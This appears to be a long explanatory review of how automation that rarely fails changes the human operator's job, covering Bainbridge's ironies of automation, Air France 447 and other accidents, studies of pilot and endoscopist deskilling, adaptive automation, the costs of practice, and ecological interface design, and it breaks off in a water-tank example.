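# Redesigning the human operator's role in highly automated systems that rarely fail

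## The operator's task when failures are rare, novel and hard to understand

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. The operator is the person responsible for this supervision. Examples include an airline pilot in cruise, the staff of a reactor control room, the safety driver in a driverless car and the person who oversees AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction.

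Such systems differ in their degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. They also differ in their fallback, the state or action a system turns to when it cannot continue normally. A reactor can shut down and a car can usually stop, but an airliner over the ocean can do neither, so its fallback is for the crew to take over.

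Many of these systems are also robust. They are built to absorb the faults their designers foresaw, and they seldom fail visibly. This changes the operator's job, because operators no longer encounter the faults that the system absorbs, and the failures that still occur come disproportionately from faults nobody foresaw. The redundancy that absorbs faults can also hide small ones until they add up.

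### What automation leaves to the operator

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient try to remove the operator from the system, but they cannot automate everything. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, whether or not people do them well or the tasks together make a sensible job. These tasks amount to monitoring the automatic system and, when it isn't working properly, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

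Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These physical skills fade without use, a loss known as deskilling. Someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may therefore handle the plant like a beginner, and will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they have less skill and a heavier workload.

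Knowledge decays in a similar way. Operators use what they know about how the process behaves to work out what to do in unfamiliar situations. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom theory alone does little good. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

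Even an operator with good skills and deep knowledge needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm in an automated process has no time to do this. He has lost track of the process because the machine has been controlling it, a problem known as being out of the loop. He lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

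Monitoring is difficult because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, a finding Bainbridge cited from Norman Mackworth's vigilance research. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A long period without failures weakens attention further and can feed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The operator also cannot check the machine's decisions one by one, because it makes them faster and on more variables than a person can follow, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement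 was not good enough, it is unclear what he should judge them by, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge concludes that automation removes the operator from continuous control of the process but leaves them a job that only someone in continuous control could do. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the most investment in operator training. Bainbridge ran no experiment, and much of her case rests on reasoning from a small number of process control studies. Researchers still dispute whether more automation makes operators worse at handling failures, but her description of the job has held up well enough that most later proposals start from it.

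### Rarity, novelty and epistemic failure

A failure can be rare, novel or hard for the operator to understand. These properties often occur together, but each deprives the operator of something different.

When failures are rare, operators get less practice at handling them and become less vigilant. A rare failure may still be well understood in advance. Few airline pilots ever lose an engine on take-off, but they rehearse it, have a procedure for it, and can see it clearly on their instruments.

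Operators have no learned rules for a failure that nobody anticipated, because no procedure or simulator session covers it. Bainbridge noted that procedures can never cover every possibility, so designers rely on the operator to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. A failure that engineers have studied for years can also be new to the crew that faces it.

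In an epistemic failure, the operator, and often the designer, does not know what state the system is in or why. Even a complete set of procedures does not help an operator who cannot tell which one applies. Such failures need not be rare or grave. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses "phantom braking", in which a partly automated car brakes for no good reason, often because the software has misread a sensor or a camera image. The driver feels the braking but cannot see what prompted it.

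### When the designers are the ones who do not know

The word "epistemic" has a second use in writing about accidents. It comes from the sociologist John Downer and concerns engineers' knowledge. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines his main case, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, in detail. On 28 April 1988, this Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when it lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft with everyone else aboard.

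Boeing's engineers had good reasons to think this could not happen. They had divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to divert a spreading crack, so that a rupture would flap open at one panel and release the pressure harmlessly. The design also tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks form around rivet holes as a fuselage ages, but believed that none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between inspections. On the Aloha aircraft, salt water had seeped into imperfectly bonded joints and corroded them. A row of tiny cracks, each running from one rivet towards the next, then abruptly joined into a single long crack that the straps failed to divert.

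Boeing's engineers had tested the fuselage. They expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the tears stayed within the limit. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the intended life of the aircraft, and found no major cracks. But that test was based on the assumption that a fuselage ages with the number of flights, and it left out years of sea air and faulty bonding. The same belief had shaped both the design and the tests, so the tests could not expose it. Downer ties this to what philosophers call the problem of relevance, which is that a tester can control only a finite number of the unlimited factors that might matter.

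*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) defines an epistemic accident as one that happens when a design assumption proves false even though experts had logically consistent grounds for holding it. Downer contrasts this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several trivial faults coincide in a way too improbable for anyone to anticipate. Perrow's example is the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island. An epistemic accident can come from a single false belief, and will tend to recur until somebody corrects that belief. Downer concedes that critics can contest any particular example. In the case of Aloha 243, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance programme. But the general point does not depend on any one example. If some well-founded engineering beliefs are false, some failures will be missing from every list engineers draw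 up, and so from the procedures and training based on those lists.

The engineers' ignorance and the operator's ignorance can occur separately. The pilots of Aloha 243 did not know why part of the roof was gone, but they found that the aircraft still responded to the controls, which was enough to land it. Air France 447, two decades later, was nearly the reverse. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a procedure for it, but the crew never worked out that this was the fault they had.

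### Skills, rules, knowledge and the kinds of automation failure

The engineer Jens Rasmussen divided human control of a system into three levels, which help to identify which abilities a crew has lost. In the summary by van Paassen and colleagues, the skill level consists of trained patterns of perception and movement, such as holding a car in its lane. At the rule level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a known response. At the knowledge level, no practised routine or written rule fits, so the person uses an understanding of how the system works to interpret the available information, compares the present state with the goal, and makes a plan. This reasoning takes time and requires the right facts.

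The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the risk of relying on pilots to respond at the rule level. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which trimmed the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS acted only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, for 8.5 seconds at a time, and repeated the action for as long as the conditions held. Boeing's designers and test pilots expected that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise runaway trim and apply the existing checklist. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS together with many other alarms, and the pilots were already busy with several apparent problems when the trimming began. In a thought experiment at the knowledge level, Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the angle-of-attack signal, which the pilots'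 instruments did not show. That person would have seen the signal indicate a stall throughout a normal take-off and climb, and would have concluded that the sensor had failed.

The MAX case also shows that "automation failure" is hard to define, since the MCAS software did what its designers had programmed it to do. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that definitions that are too narrow or too broad weaken the models researchers use to predict how people perform when automation fails. They distinguish three kinds of failure in the automation and its use, and put human and organisational slips in a separate category.

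An elementary failure is the breakdown of an isolated component, as when ice on the instruments of Midwest Express Flight 490 left its crew without a reliable airspeed reading. A systemic failure arises from the way equipment, logic and functions interact. In the fatal accident of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the automatic throttle wrongly entered the mode for the last moments before touchdown and cut the power, while the autopilot continued to fly the approach. A third kind is a breakdown of interaction between person and machine, as on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, where the automation was in a mode the crew did not expect.

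This taxonomy sorts events by their visible symptoms, and one accident can show several of them. Turkish Airlines 1951, for example, also involved a mode change that was easy to miss. The taxonomy is useful mainly because its categories differ in how they can be detected. A broken component can trigger an alarm. In a systemic failure, every part may be working, so there may be nothing to trigger one. In a breakdown of interaction, the fault may exist only in the operator's understanding of the machine.

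### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders in its final report of July 2012. At about 02:00 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying, while the other, who had considerably more experience, was monitoring from the left-hand seat.

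At about 02:10 ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The crew could in principle have seen this at once, but the alarm that sounded when the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 caught their attention instead. The automatic thrust control then disconnected too. The crew now knew that they had to fly by hand and that the aircraft was rolling to the right, but not why the autopilot had disconnected. The flight-control computers had run a check designed to detect the blockage of several probes, and had rejected the speed data. Yet the cockpit's fault screen listed only the consequences and did not show that the airspeed was unreliable. One line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead a pilot to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

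The same check changed the control law, the software that converts movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces. The change from "normal law" to "alternate law" removed the protection that prevents a pilot from stalling the A330. The monitoring pilot read the change aloud within seconds, but it is doubtful that the pilot flying realized the aircraft could now stall. Apart from a small red flag beside the speed scale, the display gave no explicit sign of which protections remained.

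By then both pilots had said that the speeds were wrong. That was enough information to call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which the crew sets a suitable nose angle and thrust, but neither pilot did. The BEA attributed this partly to training. Their simulator session some months earlier had produced no fault messages, whereas the real event produced a stream of them and looked much more complicated than the loss of one kind of reading. Meanwhile the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The other pilot could not easily see what he was doing with the sidestick, but noticed the climb on the instruments and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying's correction was too small. The left-hand speed reading became valid again after 29 seconds, but by then the crew had begun to distrust the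 instruments.

At 02:10:51 the stall warning began, and a synthetic voice repeated "stall" for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes too large for air to flow smoothly over it, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The crew could hear the warning and could probably feel the buffet, the shaking that comes with an approaching stall, but neither pilot mentioned either. The A330 had no direct display of angle of attack, and the mark for the stall speed had vanished from the speed scale. An altitude alarm had been sounding for most of the preceding 46 seconds. The crew's training material linked buffet with excessive speed as well as with stalling, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that indicate where to point the nose, had reappeared and was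 indicating up. The BEA thought it likely that the pilot flying followed the bars, which would be a clear case of automation bias, and suggested that he feared he was flying too fast. Both are inferences from stick movements and a few spoken words.

The captain came back at about 02:11:42. Seconds later the stall warning stopped, though the aircraft was deep in a stall, falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When measured airspeed drops below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning cannot sound without them. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up again and the warning stopped. The manuals didn't describe how the warning worked, so the crew had no way of knowing that it had stopped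 because it lacked valid data. They could still see from their instruments that the nose was raised, engine power was high and altitude was falling rapidly, and someone with time to think would have recognised these as signs of a stall. The captain had the least chance of doing so because he had seen none of what led up to it. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

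Control failed at the levels of skill, rules and knowledge. The co-pilots had never practised hand-flying at high altitude, and had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude. A rule for the situation existed, but they did not connect it with what they saw. To reason from knowledge, they needed time and an angle-of-attack reading, and they had neither. The automation also had both an elementary failure, the blocked probes, and a systemic one, the logic that silenced the stall warning when it was most needed.

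The BEA found that in earlier incidents of this type, almost every crew that heard a stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant, and crews that lost their airspeed readings in cruise never seemed to apply the emergency manoeuvre. Those crews survived because they stayed close to their flight path. Airbus has stressed the erratic handling of the crew that crashed, and their inputs were certainly wrong, but the earlier incidents are evidence against attributing the crash to two unusually poor pilots. Before the crash, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had taken the safe outcomes as a sign that the written procedure controlled the risk.

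The French courts have moved in the same direction. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter, holding that nobody had proved the companies' mistakes caused the crash. The Paris Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2026. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge faulted the lower court for overlooking the causal chain in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reported that both companies plan to appeal, so legal responsibility remains unsettled.

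### The proposals

Different proposals address different parts of this problem. Some would return part of the routine work to operators so that they keep their skills and their feel for the process. Others would redesign displays to show the process itself and the limits of the automation, or have operators stabilise the system before looking for the fault. Trainers have tried to prepare people for failures that nobody has listed, and some engineers would rather build simpler systems in which small faults show early. The most radical proposal would remove operators from emergency intervention entirely. Advocates of these proposals disagree most about whether more automation makes failures harder to handle, and about when a person should have the authority to override the machine.

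## Giving operators part of the routine work back

If operators lose their skill and their feel for the process because the machine does the work, the obvious remedy is to let them do some of it. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that process operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. Most later schemes are variations on that idea that differ in which part of the work the operator does and when.

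There is a strong case for giving operators part of the routine work back, because doing it maintains both their skill and their situation awareness. Training away from the job can maintain only the skill, since a pilot can't learn what an aircraft is doing tonight from a simulator session last spring. Routine work also maintains general competence without requiring anyone to predict which failure will occur.

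Giving operators some routine work back also addresses Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists some traditional ways of dividing work between people and machines: give each task to whichever does it better, automate whatever a machine can do, or choose the cheapest arrangement. A designer can follow any of these without considering whether the remaining tasks will keep the operator competent.

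### Leaving the operator part of the task

One variant is intermediate automation, in which the machine permanently does part of a task and the operator does the rest. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) contrasts this with the older practice of assigning each task entirely to either a person or a machine.

The best-known experiment behind giving operators routine work back is Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using coded rules, and varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley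 and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since someone who only reads the machine's answer takes in less than someone who has to produce one. The experiment concerns awareness in the moment, so it does not show that skills fade over years. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues supports the finding on awareness, though researchers dispute how to interpret it.

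*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) found a related effect in pilots. They always did a tracking task and a monitoring task by hand, but the amount of help they had with a third task, hitting a target, varied from none to full automation. In the partial condition, a computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In the full condition, the computer also released the weapon. Tracking was worst with no help, so the automation was useful. But pilots responded faster on the monitoring task in the partial condition than in the full one, although the monitoring task was the same in both.

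### Handing tasks back at intervals

A designer can also automate a task fully and return it to the operator occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute flight simulation sessions. Participants did tracking and fuel management by hand while monitoring an automated system that managed the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

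For the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at noticing engine automation failures. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both hand-back groups detected significantly more of them. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the benefit probably came from renewed attention or a fresher sense of how the engine readings normally behave. Brief manual work is therefore a simple remedy for poor vigilance. It is less clear how well it would work in real operations, because the experiment's failures were frequent enough to measure detection within an hour and a half, while a real operator may wait years for one.

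If tasks return to the operator on a fixed schedule, they can arrive at a bad moment. Researchers have therefore tried systems that reallocate tasks in response to events or to the operator's workload or performance. They call a system "adaptive" if the machine starts the change and "adaptable" if the operator does. Hilburn studied reallocation in response to workload, using pupil size as one measure of mental effort. Under heavy traffic, pupil size was about the same whether the work stayed manual or stayed automated, perhaps because effort was already at its maximum. His physiological data still suggested that shifting tasks back and forth between operator and machine can keep workload manageable.

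*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive and adaptable automation. Task performance was about 0.35 standard deviations better than with fixed automation or manual control (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). Measures of safety, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, improved by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55), and workload fell by about 0.50. These gains are modest and come from a single-author conference paper that combines very different tasks. They are also weak evidence about the effects of giving operators more practice, because many adaptive systems give a busy operator more help, which is the reverse of handing work back. None of the 35 studies measured long-term skill retention. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards, and one of these found no difference while the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

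In Johnson's comparison, systems triggered by the operator's state, such as high workload, produced the largest gains, and systems triggered by poor performance produced the smallest. People can resent a machine that takes over after a small slip, and some studies found that such takeovers increased fatigue and anxiety. The performance trigger in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues worked well, but it gave operators who monitored poorly more work rather than less.

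If a workload trigger gives tasks to the machine when things get busy and returns them when things are quiet, the operator practises only in easy conditions, while failures tend to raise the workload. A compromise is to let the operator overrule the system's choice. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes such a hybrid for a simulated robotic arm. It improved performance, but it depends on the operator having time to intervene. Each transfer can also cause confusion about who has the task. Johnson warns that operators may fail to take over because they expect the automation to cope. Skraaning and Jamieson list this breakdown of interaction as a kind of automation failure.

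### Sharing the controls and dividing the job

The schemes above trade control between the person and the machine, whereas in shared control both act at once. In a car, for example, a motor can press the steering wheel towards the path the computer has calculated while the driver keeps hold of the wheel and can push back. The driver never leaves the task, and can feel what the automation is doing without looking at a display. A linked control of this kind would have helped on Air France 447, where one pilot could not easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick. But to overrule the computer, the driver has to notice that it is wrong and then overcome the motor's force. Shared control also mainly exercises manual skills, and studies of pilots suggest that other skills fade faster.

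In its four-year LOKI project, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), which carries out some air traffic control tasks by itself and coordinates with a human controller over who does what. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, teams of human controllers and DIRC handled up to 25% more simulated traffic than the maximum workload defined for an airspace sector.

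This is good evidence about capacity, but a higher capacity could make a failure worse. If an airline network came to depend on the extra 25%, a controller who lost DIRC at a busy time would have to handle more traffic alone than the sector's limit allows. Controllers already report a similar problem with existing automation. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in Europe, North America and elsewhere for her doctorate. In a 2026 allAfrica article, she reported complacency, overreliance, fading manual skills and a heavier workload when automation failed. These are controllers' own accounts, and she gave no figures for how common each problem was.

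### Which skills pilots lose

Returning work to operators helps only if it exercises the abilities they are losing. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) investigated which abilities pilots lose. The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours and had spent 73% of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it between waypoints.

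The pilots' hand-flying had held up well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The group went off course in one of 48 assignments when flying arrivals that way. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not significant.

The pilots had more trouble with partial automation. During missed approaches, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by hand but left thrust to the automatic throttle, and only 2 of 32 when they controlled both. They made similar errors on arrival, which led Casner and colleagues to suspect that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes problems when the autopilot is off. Pilots may therefore need separate practice with partial automation.

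The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer. They remembered how to work the equipment, and 15 of the 16 reached the beacon, but they lost track of what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

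The experimenters also switched off the system that announces instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. When an altimeter lagged, 12 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. The last fault blocked the airspeed sensors, much as ice did on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots diagnosed it, but 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning between four and thirteen times before resolving the problem.

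About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation does. But the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally vary their attention, so some may simply be less attentive, whatever automation they use.

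Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their manual control skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, picture their position and recognise abnormal situations.

Other work shows that hand-flying does get worse without practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

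*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. On an approach without autopilot, seven of the captains (26%) exceeded the limits allowed in licensing tests, compared with two of the first officers (7%). The captains were on average 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap.

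These results are compatible with the 747 study, which counted an approach as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues applied a tighter limit. Pilots seem to lose precision well before they lose the ability to fly the aircraft. They may not notice the loss. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline licence while believing that they were still highly skilled. This is a reason not to let operators decide for themselves when they need practice.

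There is some contrary evidence. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared voluntary incident reports about hand-flown landings and found no significant difference between pilots of traditional and advanced aircraft. But pilots who have not noticed a decline in their skills are unlikely to report one.

### Endoscopists who worked with and without AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. It includes only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

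Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of detection were still about 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

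Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. That reading is less certain because, after the software was introduced, the endoscopists still did nearly half of the procedures in the analysis without it (648 of 1,382). The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date. The share done without it was probably larger than any practice scheme would offer, yet the endoscopists' unaided detection still fell.

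If the endoscopists really lost skill, doing half the work by hand did not protect it. It seems more likely that their behaviour changed, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. They may have come to expect marks on the screen and searched less thoroughly on days none appeared. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues cite separate research suggesting that AI reduces how much endoscopists look around the image. They describe their own study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials.

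One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title as the study, recommends that hospitals schedule "AI-off" practice, in routine work or in simulation, and audit performance with and without AI separately. The audits may be more useful, since the Polish results suggest that some unaided practice is not always enough, and a hospital has to measure unaided performance to know whether its own scheme works.

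### Rules that require practice

Employers have a reason to let practice lapse, so some regulators encourage or require it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes American efforts to keep pilots in practice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight, and was not well placed to find out how often they flew manually.

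The FAA does require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days. This minimum is low. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues averaged more than that in a month, and a quarter of them still missed the licensing standard. The rule also doesn't require practice in navigation or diagnosis, the skills that fade fastest.

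To keep an active licence, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming licensed duties. Operators also take an operating test and practise responding to specified abnormal events every year. The shift requirement keeps them familiar with the plant, but they can meet it on quiet shifts while the automation does most of the controlling. The test and practice sessions probably do more to maintain the skills needed in a failure.

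### What practice costs

Manual work takes attention as well as time. A pilot who is hand-flying has less attention left for traffic, radio calls and a colleague's mistakes. Practice also causes errors if the person is less reliable than the machine.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the scale. Suppose a system handles a million cases a year, a person makes an error in 1 case in 1,000, and the machine makes one in 10,000. Full automation produces 100 errors a year. If people do 10% of the cases by hand, they make 100 errors and the machine makes 90, for a total of 190. The practice costs 90 extra errors:

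1,000,000 × 0.10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 90

Practice is worthwhile only if it prevents at least as much harm as those 90 errors cause. If 10 failures a year reach the operators, and practice raises their chance of handling one well from 50% to 80%, it prevents three mishandled failures a year. Each of those would have to do at least as much harm as 30 routine errors. That is plausible where a mishandled failure can destroy an aircraft and a routine error means a brief deviation from the assigned altitude, but much less plausible for a system that sorts invoices.

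The organisation can limit the harm from the extra errors. Skill presumably depends on how many cases each operator does, not on the share of all cases, so a small team may need to do only 1% by hand, which would add nine errors. The organisation can also choose cases in which errors do little harm, or run the machine in the background to check the operators' work. If the check caught nine in ten human errors, the total would fall back to 100. But operators who know about the check may take less care, which would make the practice less useful.

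In medicine, giving routine work back to clinicians can harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, about eight of every 100 patients examined on "AI-off" days would have an adenoma that the endoscopist missed but would have found with AI. The true harm may be smaller, since many observational studies have found no such benefit from AI.

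Better machines make practice harder to justify. If the machine in the illustration improved tenfold, full automation would produce 10 errors a year, and 10% manual work would raise that to 109. The number of extra errors would hardly change, but people would now make nearly all of the errors. Gan and Gan reach a similar result with an economic model of an organisation that finds errors using an automated checker and human experts. With the best checker in their example, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and it saves money by giving its experts no routine practice. When the checker first fails, detection falls to 21.5%. An organisation with a worse checker detects only 86.8% while the checker works, but it keeps its experts in practice and still detects 75.0% after a failure. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that a better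 checker could lead an organisation to stop practising, and so leave it less prepared for a failure, without anyone being careless.

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that practice on normal cases may not prepare operators for abnormal ones. A pilot can hand-fly a hundred ordinary approaches and never see two instruments disagree. Even practice with faults may not transfer well. In the 747 study, pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the three faults than pilots who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would be a reason to make simulator training more varied.

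Operators still learn what normal operation looks like by doing routine work. The practice also makes basic control easier, which leaves them more attention for the problem when something goes wrong. On Air France 447, practice at hand-flying at high altitude might have led the pilot flying to make smaller corrections, but he would not have learned from it why the stall warning kept stopping.

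## Displays that show the process and the limits of the automation

Nothing in the cockpit of Air France 447 showed the crew why the stall warning kept stopping. Advocates of better displays think such gaps in information are common. They argue that operators often fail because of these gaps, and that a more skilled operator might have failed too.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists several display problems at Three Mile Island. Operators faced many similar alarms that they could not tell apart, and no instrument showed how much coolant was left or that a relief valve had stuck open. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the critical computer screen as it looked shortly before, during and after an oxygen tank exploded on the Apollo 13 spacecraft, and then plots the tank's pressure as a graph. The event is obvious on the graph, but to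 notice it on a screen of changing figures, someone has to be reading the right number at the right second and remember what it was before.

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, turn this complaint into a test. In their logical model, an operator can tell two situations apart only if the available information differs between them. Training therefore cannot help an operator distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one if both look the same on every instrument. In their example, a car has a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell a slow leak from no leak. If the light is unreliable, the driver also cannot rule out that the fluid is critically low. Moses and Shamo require the operator's knowledge to be "sound", meaning that what the operator claims to know is true, and "adequate", meaning that the operator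 can always recognise when the system is misbehaving.

### Ecological interface design

A traditional control room gives each sensor its own indicator. The main alternative is ecological interface design, a framework set out by Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) in *Ecological interface design*. "Ecological" refers to the operator's working environment, here the plant and the physical laws that govern it. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that people cannot directly see the properties of a complex plant that matter most to its goals. With one indicator per sensor, operators have to work these properties out in their heads. An ecological display shows these properties directly. It should let operators handle routine tasks by skill or rule, and support knowledge-based reasoning when they need it.

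The designer starts with a work domain analysis, which describes the plant at several levels. The top level is the plant's purpose, such as supplying water at a steady rate. The next is the laws the plant must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, followed by general functions such as pumping and storage, and finally the physical parts. Links between the levels show which parts serve which functions. In a conventional analysis, the designer works from a list of events and identifies the information operators need for each. A work domain analysis does not start from such a list, because the laws hold whatever has gone wrong.

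A water tank shows how this works. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and 10 litres per second flow in and 10 flow out. The level should stay constant, because the change in volume equals inflow minus outflow:

area × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow

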